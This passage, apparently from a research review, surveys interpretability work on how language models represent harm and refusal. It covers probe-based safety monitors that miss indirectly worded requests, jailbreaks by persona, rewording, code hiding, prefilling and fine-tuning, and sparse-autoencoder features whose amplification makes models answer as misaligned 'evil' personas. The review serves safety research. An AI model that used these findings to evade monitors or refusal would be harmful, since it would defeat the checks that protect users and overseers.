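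The refusal direction also survived fine-tuning. At the end of the template, the researchers compared the representations of harmless requests with those of harmful requests that the fine-tuned models now accepted. Adding the difference to harmless requests still caused refusals, only slightly fewer than before fine-tuning. This result fits poorly with the clear division between the two signals in the first table, where accepted harmful and harmless requests looked alike by the end of the template. The fine-tuning may have mainly changed how later steps use these signals.

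A signal that outlasts fine-tuning could serve as a safeguard. Zhao and colleagues built one, the Latent Guard, from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It averages the score s over all layers at the end of the instruction and flags a request if the result is positive. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta fine-tuned to classify content as safe or unsafe. The test cases were ones where the chat model itself had gone wrong. Each cell gives the accuracy of the Latent Guard first and that of Llama Guard second, in percent:

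| Test cases | Llama2-Chat-7B | Llama3-Instruct-8B | Qwen2-Instruct-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak by a string of odd characters | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Jailbreak by persuasion | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreak by a role-play template | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless but refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful but accepted | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

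The Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and worse in three. It did much worse on text unlike its examples. On a set of sexual content collected by OpenAI, the version based on Qwen2 caught 21.5 percent, while Llama Guard caught 92.4 percent. Adding 50 examples of that kind raised its detection rate to 94.1 percent. Qwen2's activations evidently contained information about the harm, but the original direction did not capture it.

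### Does the probe respond to harm or to wording?

Even in the original tests, persuasive rewording sometimes made a harmful request score as harmless. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) examined this more systematically by rebuilding the Latent Guard on Gemma-4-31B-IT, a newer and larger model. Karne collected 647 harmful requests and prepared versions of each that kept the aim but varied in how bluntly they stated it. The guard's threshold allowed it to flag 1 percent of ordinary prompts.

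With the most indirect wording, the guard flagged 66 percent of the requests that Gemma refused and only 24 percent of those it answered. The harm signal of the answered requests was still 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations above that of ordinary prompts, but for the refused ones it was 3.1 to 4.9 above. Zhao and colleagues had set their threshold at zero without limiting false alarms, which could explain part of the disagreement but not all of it, because even when Karne allowed the guard to flag 10 percent of ordinary prompts, it missed half of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

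Gemma does have a harmfulness direction, and it still ranks most harmful requests above harmless ones, so I would not call this a partial failure to replicate the direction's existence.

For reworded requests, the signal of harm and the tendency to refuse mostly weakened together. The pattern in which a model represents a request as harmful but answers it anyway did not carry over.

Karne traced the problem to blunt wording. In Qwen3Guard, a separate model that classifies requests, Karne computed the average shift in activations from indirect to blunt wording. Adding that shift to the activations for indirect requests that Gemma had answered raised the share Qwen3Guard flagged from 26 to 100 percent, with the text unchanged. A shift computed the same way from harmless requests worked nearly as well, so the guard was treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. A probe trained on bluntly worded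 requests can rely on the same cue and look more accurate than it is.

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) controlled for wording differently. It used pairs of harmful and safe statements to test 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Some pairs differed only by the word "not", such as a statement that a group is inferior and a statement that it is not inferior. About half of the harmful statements and about half of the safe ones contained "not", so a probe could not succeed just by detecting the word.

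Their probe learns without labels. It reads the activations for a statement followed by "Yes" and by "No", and training pushes the two scores to add up to 1. For a pair of opposite statements, the contradiction index is then

CI = (safe, yes) × (harmful, yes) + (safe, no) × (harmful, no)

If the probe gives "yes" a score of 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86, or about 0.20. With scores of 0.85 and 0.88, which amount to a "yes" to both statements, the index is about 0.77.

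As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models this changed the index by 0.32 on average, while switching from negated pairs to freely reworded ones changed it by only 0.07. The probe was therefore responding to the meaning of "not". However, it reached 75 percent accuracy in only 28 percent of the larger models' layers, so most layers showed no clear separation. The experiment also used statements rather than requests, and models may represent whether a stereotype is true differently from whether a request for a phishing email is harmful.

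### What safety training adds

Models can distinguish harmful requests before anyone trains them to refuse. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, before and after training as assistants. Probes separated harmful from harmless requests in both versions, and the later training did not systematically improve the probes. This may not be very surprising, since a model has to represent that a text is about theft to continue it well.

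Refusal did change with training. Weng and colleagues measured it by taking activations from earlier layers and applying the model's final step, which turns an activation into probabilities for the next word. Their score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of refusal words to that of compliance words. If part of a layer raises this ratio from 1 to 3, it adds log 3, about 1.1, to the score. They compared the two parts of each layer: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, which processes each token alone. After training, the MLPs added more to the score for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and this gap had grown in all 18 pairs.

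They also tested whether attention in earlier layers affects refusal through the later MLPs. Changing the attention output shifted the evidence for refusal, and resetting the later MLPs to their original outputs removed much of that shift. So attention influences refusal at least partly through these MLPs.

Harmfulness and refusal also appeared at different times in six reasoning models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Probes could detect harmfulness throughout the written reasoning, but strong evidence for refusal appeared only at the start of the final answer. However, the refusal measure relies on words such as those that open a refusal, which a model is unlikely to produce in the middle of its reasoning, so it would miss an earlier decision that took some other form.

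Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared refusal with moral judgement, which is related to detecting harm but broader. In OLMo-3-7B, the direction for refusing and the direction for judging an act wrong had a similarity of 0.10 just before the reply, well within the range expected by chance. Erasing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25 percent to zero but left moral judgement almost unchanged, at 0.73, compared with 0.75 before. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests, refusal responded mainly to a single direction for harm, while moral judgement depended on much more than that direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal responded to moral content more broadly, so the OLMo result may not hold for other models.

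### Signals of harm during writing

All these measurements stop where the reply begins. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) also measured activations during the reply, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and averaged them over the first 32 tokens. They erased the refusal direction to obtain harmful answers. They then computed a harmfulness direction for writing by subtracting the average for benign answers from the average for harmful ones, and a refusal direction for writing by subtracting the average for harmful answers from the average for refusals.

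They then measured the harm and refusal signals during three successful jailbreaks of Llama. A persona prompt left the harm signal in the request intact but suppressed the refusal signal. Rewriting the request pushed the harm signal below that of benign prompts, although the refusal signal stayed active. Hiding the request in computer code suppressed both. During the answer, the harm signal was strong for the first two attacks, while for the code attack it was weaker but still distinct from that of benign text.

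Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it, even when it missed the harm in the request. The data support a weaker conclusion, since activations during harmful and benign answers must differ simply because the texts have different content. A direction separating phishing emails from recipes would exist in any model that represents what it is writing about, whether or not it also represents the emails as harmful. The refusal signal raises a similar doubt, because it was strong during the persona and rewriting attacks while the model was complying. Chua and colleagues explain this by saying that the signal came too late to change the response.

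The similarity between the harmfulness directions for reading and writing is more useful for comparing judgement with generation. The two directions were aligned in Llama's later layers. In Qwen their similarity was 0.19 in a middle layer and 0.31 near the end, which is low but well above what two random directions would give. So some of what marks a request as harmful also marks an answer as harmful, though a shared topic could account for part of the overlap.

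HARC itself is a method of fine-tuning meant to tie harmfulness to refusal. For harmful requests it reduces the loss

max(0, m − harmfulness) + max(0, m − refusal)

where the two signals are cosine similarities and m is a target. With m = 0.5, a harmfulness signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, and training raises the refusal signal to reduce it. For harmless requests the loss pushes both signals down. The same terms apply during the answer, and two further terms teach the model to write refusals and keep its behaviour on benign prompts close to the original.

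Chua and colleagues compared HARC with six baselines, one of which is the original model. The table gives the average success rate of four jailbreaks and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions refused:

| Method | Llama: jailbreaks | Llama: harmless refused | Qwen: jailbreaks | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
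| DPO (training on preferred answers) | 6.7% | 48.8% | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| Circuit Breakers (redirects harmful activations) | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| RepBend (bends activations in training) | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| CAST (steers during use) | 35.5% | 28.3% | 58.9% | 12.6% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

On both models, some methods had lower jailbreak rates than HARC, but they refused far more harmless questions. HARC kept the models' average scores on general tasks at their original level. The code attack still succeeded 29 percent of the time on Llama and 34 percent on Qwen, and fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo the protection.

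The results are good evidence that the method works but weaker evidence for the explanation behind it. The loss raises two signals separately and does not make refusal depend on harmfulness, although the two directions did become more alike in the trained layers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data also lacked the term that preserves behaviour on benign prompts, so the coupling may not be the only reason for the low rate of needless refusals. Versions trained only on the request or only on the answer reduced jailbreaks about as much as the full method, which suggests that the signal while the model writes was not essential.

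### Which kind of sharing this supports

These experiments best support the claim that judging harm and generating text share information. Researchers can detect a signal that tracks harmfulness while a model reads a request, reasons and writes, although part of that signal may reflect topic or bluntness. There is also evidence that detection and refusal share control, because the same harmfulness direction changed verdicts and caused refusals in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

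The harmfulness direction can affect whether a model produces harmful text, by influencing refusal, without helping to compose that text. Zhao and colleagues counted refusals and verdicts but did not measure the quality of harmful answers under steering, so their results don't show whether detection and generation share control beyond refusal. To test this, researchers would need a model that no longer refuses. They could erase the harmfulness direction from it, ask for the email to the pensioner and check whether the email is still as convincing.

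Pruning can test whether different abilities share weights, which none of these experiments does. Orgad and colleagues used it and found that the sets of weights they identified for the different abilities barely overlapped.

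## Features that both detect a concept and produce it

Harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, but a model could still use one representation both to recognise a kind of text and to write it. The best evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split a model's activations into many features. Researchers can check which texts activate a feature, or amplify it and see what the model then writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) cites a famous example from 2024, in which other researchers used a feature to steer a model's answers towards the Golden Gate Bridge.

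### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder measures how strongly each feature is present in an activation, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

strength of a feature = activation · encoder vector + constant (set to 0 if below a threshold)

rebuilt activation = sum of (strength × decoder vector) over all features + constant

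Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activation plus a penalty for every active feature. Suppose the decoder vectors include (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The decoder can rebuild it as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Both are exact, but the second uses only one feature, so training favours it. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a single concept, and they label it by looking at the texts that activate it most.

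Every feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the encoder as the part that detects and the decoder as the part that generates. Training links the two because the decoder has to reconstruct what the encoder detected, but they can point in different directions. A feature that both detects and produces a concept is therefore weaker evidence of a shared representation than a single direction that does both.

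### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to study emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of the model on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. They then gave the original and the copies 44 prompts that might elicit misbehaviour, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world.

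The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, all from the model's middle layer. Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 whose average activity on these prompts had increased after fine-tuning. They amplified each one in the original GPT-4o and identified the 10 that most strongly controlled misalignment.

They call the strongest of these the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, and it also responds to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o answer in the style of a comically evil character, and turning it down made the misaligned copies less misaligned.

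The feature's activity also separated all the misaligned copies from all the aligned ones, but this is weaker evidence because the ranking that surfaced the feature used nine of the same misaligned copies. A better test mixed good and bad training examples. With 5 percent bad examples, the feature was already substantially more active, although the model still scored 0 percent on misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples made up at least 25 percent of the health-advice data or 75 percent of the code data.

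Amplifying the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions but did not increase its factual errors. A separate feature for sarcasm and satire could cause such errors.

### The same test in four open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis on open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and another on good advice about the same subject. Comparing the two copies excludes features that become more active just because the model was trained on medical text, for example. From the features that differed most in activity between the copies, they picked 25 to 39 per model whose labels suggested a connection to misalignment and amplified them one at a time in the original models.

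A second language model scored the answers to eight open-ended questions. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, and for steering it counts only settings in which at most 10 percent of answers were incoherent:

| Model | Features that induced misalignment | Best single feature | Fine-tuning on bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
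| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

In both Gemma models, amplifying one feature caused more misalignment than fine-tuning on thousands of bad answers. The feature that worked best in Gemma 3 resembles the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. It activates on attempts to jailbreak an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode, and amplifying it makes the model speak as a self-proclaimed "harmful assistant". Amplifying randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never caused coherent misalignment, so merely disturbing the model does not explain the effect.

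Four out of five candidates failed, even though their labels looked relevant and their activity had changed. The size of that change did not predict how well a feature steered the model. A feature's success at causing misalignment also did not predict its success at removing it. The features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably realign the fine-tuned models when turned down. Another Gemma 2 feature reduced misalignment to about 1 percent.

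Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated each successful feature. They found fictional villains, first-person accounts of abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning the models on these documents increased the activity of 21 of the 23 features tested, but the models often began to write like web pages and did not become coherently misaligned. The increases in feature activity that this training caused were therefore not enough to produce coherent misalignment.

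### Why reading a villain is different from judging one

It makes sense that a model would use the same feature to read and write a villain's speech, because the two tasks are almost the same for a program that continues text. To predict how the speech continues, the model needs some representation of who is speaking, and that representation is also useful for writing the rest.

Judging whether speech is harmful is a different task from continuing it, because the model has to answer a question about the speech. Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues scored what the steered models wrote, but did not test whether those models could still recognise harmful text. Amplifying the toxic persona might make a model's verdicts more lenient, since a villain could approve of the speech, or it might leave them unchanged. These experiments support the claim that the same features help control both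 recognising a voice and writing in it, which is narrower than the claim that they help control both judging harm and generating it.

### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues tested more generally whether features that respond to a concept also produce it. They sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, they applied the model's final step to the decoder vector to list the 20 tokens the feature should promote most. They then computed two scores.

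The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also on this list. The *output score* measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to write a token from the list. The researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next word. They compute

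(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

with and without amplification, and subtract. If amplification takes a token from almost zero probability to the top of the predictions with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

Few features scored high on both measures. In the first half of the layers, most features had high input scores but near-zero output scores. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between.

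One feature in layer 8 of 26 responded to the word "primary". Its input score was 0.82, but its output score was near zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promoted the word "hair" without responding to it. When the researchers amplified it moderately, the model continued "She saw" by describing a girl whose hair was a mess.

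The "primary" feature influenced the text the way reading the word would, by making "school" a likely continuation. Similarly, amplifying a harmfulness feature might make the model behave as if it had just read a harmful request, which chat models usually refuse. This fits the earlier finding that adding a harmfulness direction to harmless requests causes refusals.

A few features scored high on both measures, but many of these also promoted text likely to follow what they detected. One responded to "contact" and, when amplified, made the model write "lenses" over and over.

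These scores are less informative about persona features, which came from the middle layers, where both scores tend to be low. Both scores depend on a list of particular tokens, but Wang and colleagues note that many of their features activate on tokens with no obvious connection to the concept. A feature for villainous speech can respond to a whole passage without favouring any word in it. Arad and colleagues' results are good evidence that detecting and producing *words* usually involve different features, but the same may not hold for broader traits.

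### Good detectors that steer poorly

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection and steering on the same 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the detection test, a score of 1 means that a method always ranks texts containing the concept above texts without it, and 0.5 is chance. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the researchers push it towards the concept. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give

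3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5

and a rating of 0 on any of them makes the whole score 0. These are the averages over both models:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Trained linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

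The probe detected concepts as well as the difference of averages did, but its steering score was less than half as high. Choosing autoencoder features for how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on steering, better than every method in the table.

The toy model from earlier suggests one reason a good probe can be a poor steering vector. Harmful requests there averaged (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). Suppose each extra unit of length adds (1, 1) to the activation. A long harmless request might then have the activation (3, 3). The difference of averages, (2, 0), gives it a score of 6, the same as a typical harmful request. A trained probe can avoid this mistake by learning the direction (1, −1), on which length cancels out. A typical harmful request scores 2 on it, and harmless requests of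 any length score 0.

The direction (2, 0) is better for steering because adding it to the harmless average gives (3, 1), the harmful average. Adding the probe's direction instead gives the activation (2, 0), which belongs to a harmful request one unit shorter. The probe's direction changes length as well as harm because a good detector has to cancel out whatever else varies. Similarly, Jørgensen and Hansen do not expect encoder vectors to represent features cleanly.

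ReFT-r1 shows that researchers can train one vector to do fairly well at both detecting a concept and producing it. This is some evidence that models use the same representation for both tasks, but the training would produce such a vector even if the model normally used a different one for each.

Autoencoder features may also steer better than AxBench suggests. Arad and colleagues reran its steering test on Gemma-2-9B and discarded features with low output scores. This filter raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 (86 percent) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (21 percent), partly by dropping concepts whose features did not work. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to the lower scores in AxBench, which were 0.191 and 0.140.

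Jørgensen and Hansen's results fit less well with a division between features that detect a concept and features that produce it. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and looked for features in Gemma-2-9B whose activity matched the posts' user-assigned tags, such as "baseball". They then amplified the 50 best matches. Their full method also filters features by output score, but omitting this filter made only a modest difference. On several of the sites, amplifying the selected features steered the model about as well as a light form of fine-tuning, but less well than prompting.

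So features chosen because they detect a topic can also produce it. AxBench had to find a feature for each of its 500 concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only features that matched a tag unusually well, which may explain the different results. Jørgensen and Hansen also measured activity over whole posts, and a feature that stays active throughout a discussion of baseball is probably closer to a persona feature than to one that responds to the word "primary". Even so, detection seems to be an imperfect guide to which features steer best. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several steering methods and tasks, and found that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour does not give the best steering.

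### Harmfulness directions as detectors and controls

Harmfulness directions show a similar gap. OLMo-3-7B is an open model whose developers published checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. Before training, when the weights are random, a direction computed as a difference of averages already separates harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in an ordinary test. The untrained network cannot represent harm, so the direction must reflect differences in wording. The untrained model's score drops to about chance when the harmless test requests are edited versions of the harmful ones with the same sentence structure.

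Steering the finished model with directions from the earliest checkpoints produces incoherent text or has no reliable effect, although these directions looked like excellent detectors. Directions from later in training change how often the model refuses, and those from after safety training have a strong effect. Pushing towards harmfulness can make the model refuse almost everything, while pushing away from it lowers the refusal rate only a little, so the direction seems to be one of several influences on refusal. Like Zhao and colleagues' experiments, these tests did not measure the quality of harmful answers.

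Guan and colleagues found that probes detected harmful responses well but simple steering barely affected a jailbreak. They also trained models with DPO, which adjusts the weights to favour preferred answers. With the same amount of training data, DPO reduced the jailbreak's success rate from 41.1 to 2.7 percent. On a second attack, which tells the model not to refuse, the success rate was 28.8 percent without intervention, 28.9 percent with probe-based steering and 1.7 percent with DPO. The examples therefore contained enough information to change the models' behaviour, even though adding a direction computed from them had little effect.

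Guan and colleagues also used the probes to block harmful responses. Fine-tuning on harmless data had weakened DPO's protection in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and jailbreaks then succeeded 50.0 percent of the time on average. Adding a rule that blocked the responses a probe flagged reduced this to 4.2 percent.

### One direction, different uses

As in the example of the pensioner's email, a direction can influence judging and writing through different components. In the toy model, suppose that one component bases its verdict on the first number alone, while another chooses the words of an email using half the first number plus the second:

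verdict score = first number

writing score = 0.5 × first number + second number

Adding (2, 0) raises the verdict score by 2 and the writing score by 1, so the direction influences both tasks. But if the first number is set to zero, the verdict component loses its only input, while the writing component still has the second number. This may explain why some features in Vetter and colleagues' experiments caused misalignment when amplified but did not remove it when turned down. Fine-tuning may have changed several numbers that affect the writing, and turning down a feature reverses only some of that change.

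Experiments on arithmetic have identified components that matter specifically for checking. *The Validation Gap* (2025) examined how four small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, its mathematical version, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Phi-3-Mini) detect errors in worked sums. The models relied in part on *consistency heads*, units of the attention mechanism that respond when the digits of a calculated result match or fail to match those of the final answer.

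This comparison catches an error only if the two numbers differ. If a solution states that 7 + 8 = 16 and then gives 16 as the final answer, the numbers match and the comparison misses the mistake. Replacing the activations of a few of these heads significantly improved all four models' detection of such consistent errors. Calculating 7 + 8 does not require comparing two written answers, so this part of checking probably uses mechanisms that addition does not need.

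## Removing weights to see which abilities fail together

Pruning tests whether judging harm and writing harmful text need the same weights, which would be the strongest kind of sharing. Orgad and colleagues pruned three chat models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) by setting to zero the weights that mattered most for writing harmful responses. They then tested whether the models could still refuse harmful requests, recognise them and explain why they are harmful. They compared all four abilities, including writing harmful responses, in only the first two models.

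### Scoring each weight

The method needs examples of harmful responses, which these models usually refuse to write. Orgad and colleagues therefore disabled refusal in a copy of each model and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. For each answer they computed a loss, which is low when the model is likely to write that answer:

loss = −log(probability of the answer)

The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. Each weight's score is

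score = weight × gradient

Setting a weight to zero changes it by minus its own value, so the loss changes by roughly minus the score. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2. The score is their product, −0.1, so removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1 and multiplies the probability of the harmful answer by e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, which means the weight was helping to produce that answer. A second weight of 0.5 with a gradient of +0.2 scores +0.1, and removing it would make the harmful answer more likely. An earlier version of the method ignored the sign and would have ranked both weights equally. In a real model, a single weight has a far smaller effect than in this example.

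The researchers averaged the scores over all the answers and listed the weights with the most negative averages. They made a second list from 412 ordinary instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign, because a weight that strongly affects ordinary tasks in either direction is worth keeping. Then they subtracted one list from the other:

pruned weights = top weights for harmful answers − top weights for ordinary tasks

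They tried different lengths for the two lists and, among the settings that brought the harmfulness score below 0.1 on 100 further requests, chose the one with the best trivia accuracy.

The score assumes the loss changes linearly with each weight and considers each weight separately, but pruning removes tens of thousands of weights at once, and they may interact. The score therefore only helps choose which weights to remove, and the evidence comes from testing the pruned model.

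### What the pruned models can no longer write

Orgad and colleagues tested the models on new requests about malware, hate speech, physical harm, privacy violations and adult content. Because the original models refuse most such requests, they used jailbreaks. One was prefilling, in which the researcher writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues it. The pruned models often continued by repeating a single letter or a phrase about not providing such information.

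The table shows average harmfulness before and after pruning under three other attacks:

| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play instruction, request in ten languages | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 invented examples of an assistant complying | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

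With 256 invented examples, pruning reduced harmfulness in every case, but some of the ability remained. When the researchers both removed refusal and prefilled the answer, the pruned Llama still scored 0.35, about half the original model's 0.67. With only 16 examples, the pruned Llama scored 0.245 and the original 0.218, so pruning gave no protection.

Two control experiments show that the choice of weights matters. Removing the same number of random weights, matched for size and position in the network, had almost no effect on harmfulness or general ability. Removing the next-ranked weights on the harmful list reduced harmfulness less than removing the top-ranked ones. The earlier trivia experiment also showed that the method can't separate every ability from the rest.

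To test whether different harms depend on the same weights, Orgad and colleagues used examples of one kind of harm to choose which weights to remove, then tested the model on another kind. They excluded examples that belonged to both categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. Removing the weights chosen for one category substantially reduced harmful writing in all the others. The weights chosen for different harms also overlapped more with each other than with weights chosen for trivia.

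These categories may be linked by the models having learned to refuse them, rather than by harmfulness itself. Orgad and colleagues found evidence of this when they asked harmless questions about personal finance, which resemble some forbidden requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3 to 70.1 percent after pruning. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen still answered most questions but began 73.0 percent of its replies with an apology. The pruned weights therefore seem to support writing about sensitive topics, including some harmless ones.

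Orgad and colleagues' results on emergent misalignment suggest that the mechanism they call unified is only partly so. When they pruned weights identified from bad advice in a narrow domain, later fine-tuning on such advice caused substantially less emergent misalignment. Pruning the weights for harmful responses reduced it only occasionally.

### Testing all four abilities

The central experiment compares the two smaller models before and after the removal of the generation weights:

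| | Llama 8B before | Llama 8B after | Qwen 14B before | Qwen 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1)* | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests called harmful* | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful* | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Detection questions refused | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |
| Quality of explanations (1–5)* | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
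| Requests for an explanation refused | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Trivia accuracy | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

*With the start of the answer supplied.

After pruning, Llama almost entirely lost its ability to write harmful answers but still called every harmful request harmful. This is hard to explain if both abilities need the same weights. The pruned Llama also explained why a request is harmful nearly as well as before. These explanations take a paragraph, so the result isn't explained by a long text being harder to write than a one-word verdict.

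Detection did suffer, though. Llama's false alarms on harmless requests rose from 2 to 32 percent, which also makes its perfect record on harmful requests less impressive, since a model that says "harmful" more readily will miss less. The detection score, which averages the accuracy on the two kinds of request, fell from about 0.99 to

(1.00 + 0.68) / 2 = 0.84

For Qwen, it fell from about 1.00 to 0.89. These losses are moderate compared with the collapse in harmful writing, but larger than the loss in trivia accuracy.

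As another side effect of pruning, Qwen refused 91 percent of the questions that only asked for a verdict. It gave verdicts when the researchers started its answer with "Based on my analysis of this request, the answer is". To get explanations, they supplied the first ten tokens of an expected answer, which makes the task easier, but they gave the original models the same help. Orgad and colleagues describe refusal as a gate in front of abilities that remain intact. That fits the verdicts Qwen gave after the prefix, but it also means that researchers can see the dissociation only by bypassing refusal.

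### Removing refusal, explanation and detection

Orgad and colleagues also chose weights for each of the other abilities and removed those instead. For refusal, they tried two sets of weights. The larger set came from an earlier method that scores refusals directly, and the smaller came from the opposite end of the ranking for harmful answers, where the weights suppress such answers.

| Weights removed | Llama: harmful called harmful | Llama: harmless called harmful | Qwen: harmful called harmful | Qwen: harmless called harmful |
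|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 2% | 99% | 0% |
| Refusal, larger set | 99% | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Refusal, smaller set | 99% | 39% | 63% | 0% |
| Explanation | 17% | 12% | 99% | 0% |
| Detection | – | – | 0% | 0% |

Removing either set of refusal weights left the models able to write harmful text. Llama's refusals fell from 85 percent to 11 percent with the larger set removed and 6 percent with the smaller, and its harmfulness scores were 0.78 and 0.73, respectively. Together with the first experiment, this gives a double dissociation, because removing the generation weights stops harmful writing but not refusal, and removing the refusal weights does the opposite. The selection method partly guarantees this result for the smaller set, since that set and the generation weights come from opposite ends of one ranking. The larger set is better evidence because it was chosen from refusals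 themselves.

Refusal and detection are harder to separate. With the larger set of refusal weights removed, Qwen called only 18 percent of harmful requests harmful. It also gave strange explanations. For example, when asked why instructions for pirating software would be harmful, it answered that "pirate software" might mean games about pirates. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, Qwen2-Instruct-7B still recognised harmful requests after being steered away from refusal. Either the refusal weights in the newer Qwen do more than move activations along a refusal direction, or the two models work differently.

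Llama made the opposite error, classifying many harmless requests as harmful. This error is closer to what Zhao and colleagues saw when steering away from refusal changed "no" answers to "yes". Part of Llama's miscalibration may therefore come from a weaker tendency to answer "no" rather than a change in how it judges harm.

The best evidence that judging harm and generating text share weights comes from the explanation weights in Llama. Removing them ruined the model's explanations, made its answers to harmful requests incoherent and left it unable to give a clear verdict on most requests, while its trivia accuracy stayed at 67 percent. But the removal also damaged its verdicts on harmless requests, so Llama may use these weights to analyze requests in general. Removing the explanation weights in Qwen made its explanations worse, but it still recognized 99 percent of harmful requests.

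Orgad and colleagues could not isolate detection in Llama. As they removed more of the weights for it, detection, trivia accuracy and the coherence of the model's answers declined together. They did isolate it in Qwen, in the sense that the pruned model answered "no" to every request, but the model may have done so because it no longer recognised harm or because it could no longer say "yes". The second explanation is a serious possibility, since Qwen's average on six reasoning tests, at least one of which consists of yes-or-no questions, fell from 66 to 51 percent, much more than after any other removal.

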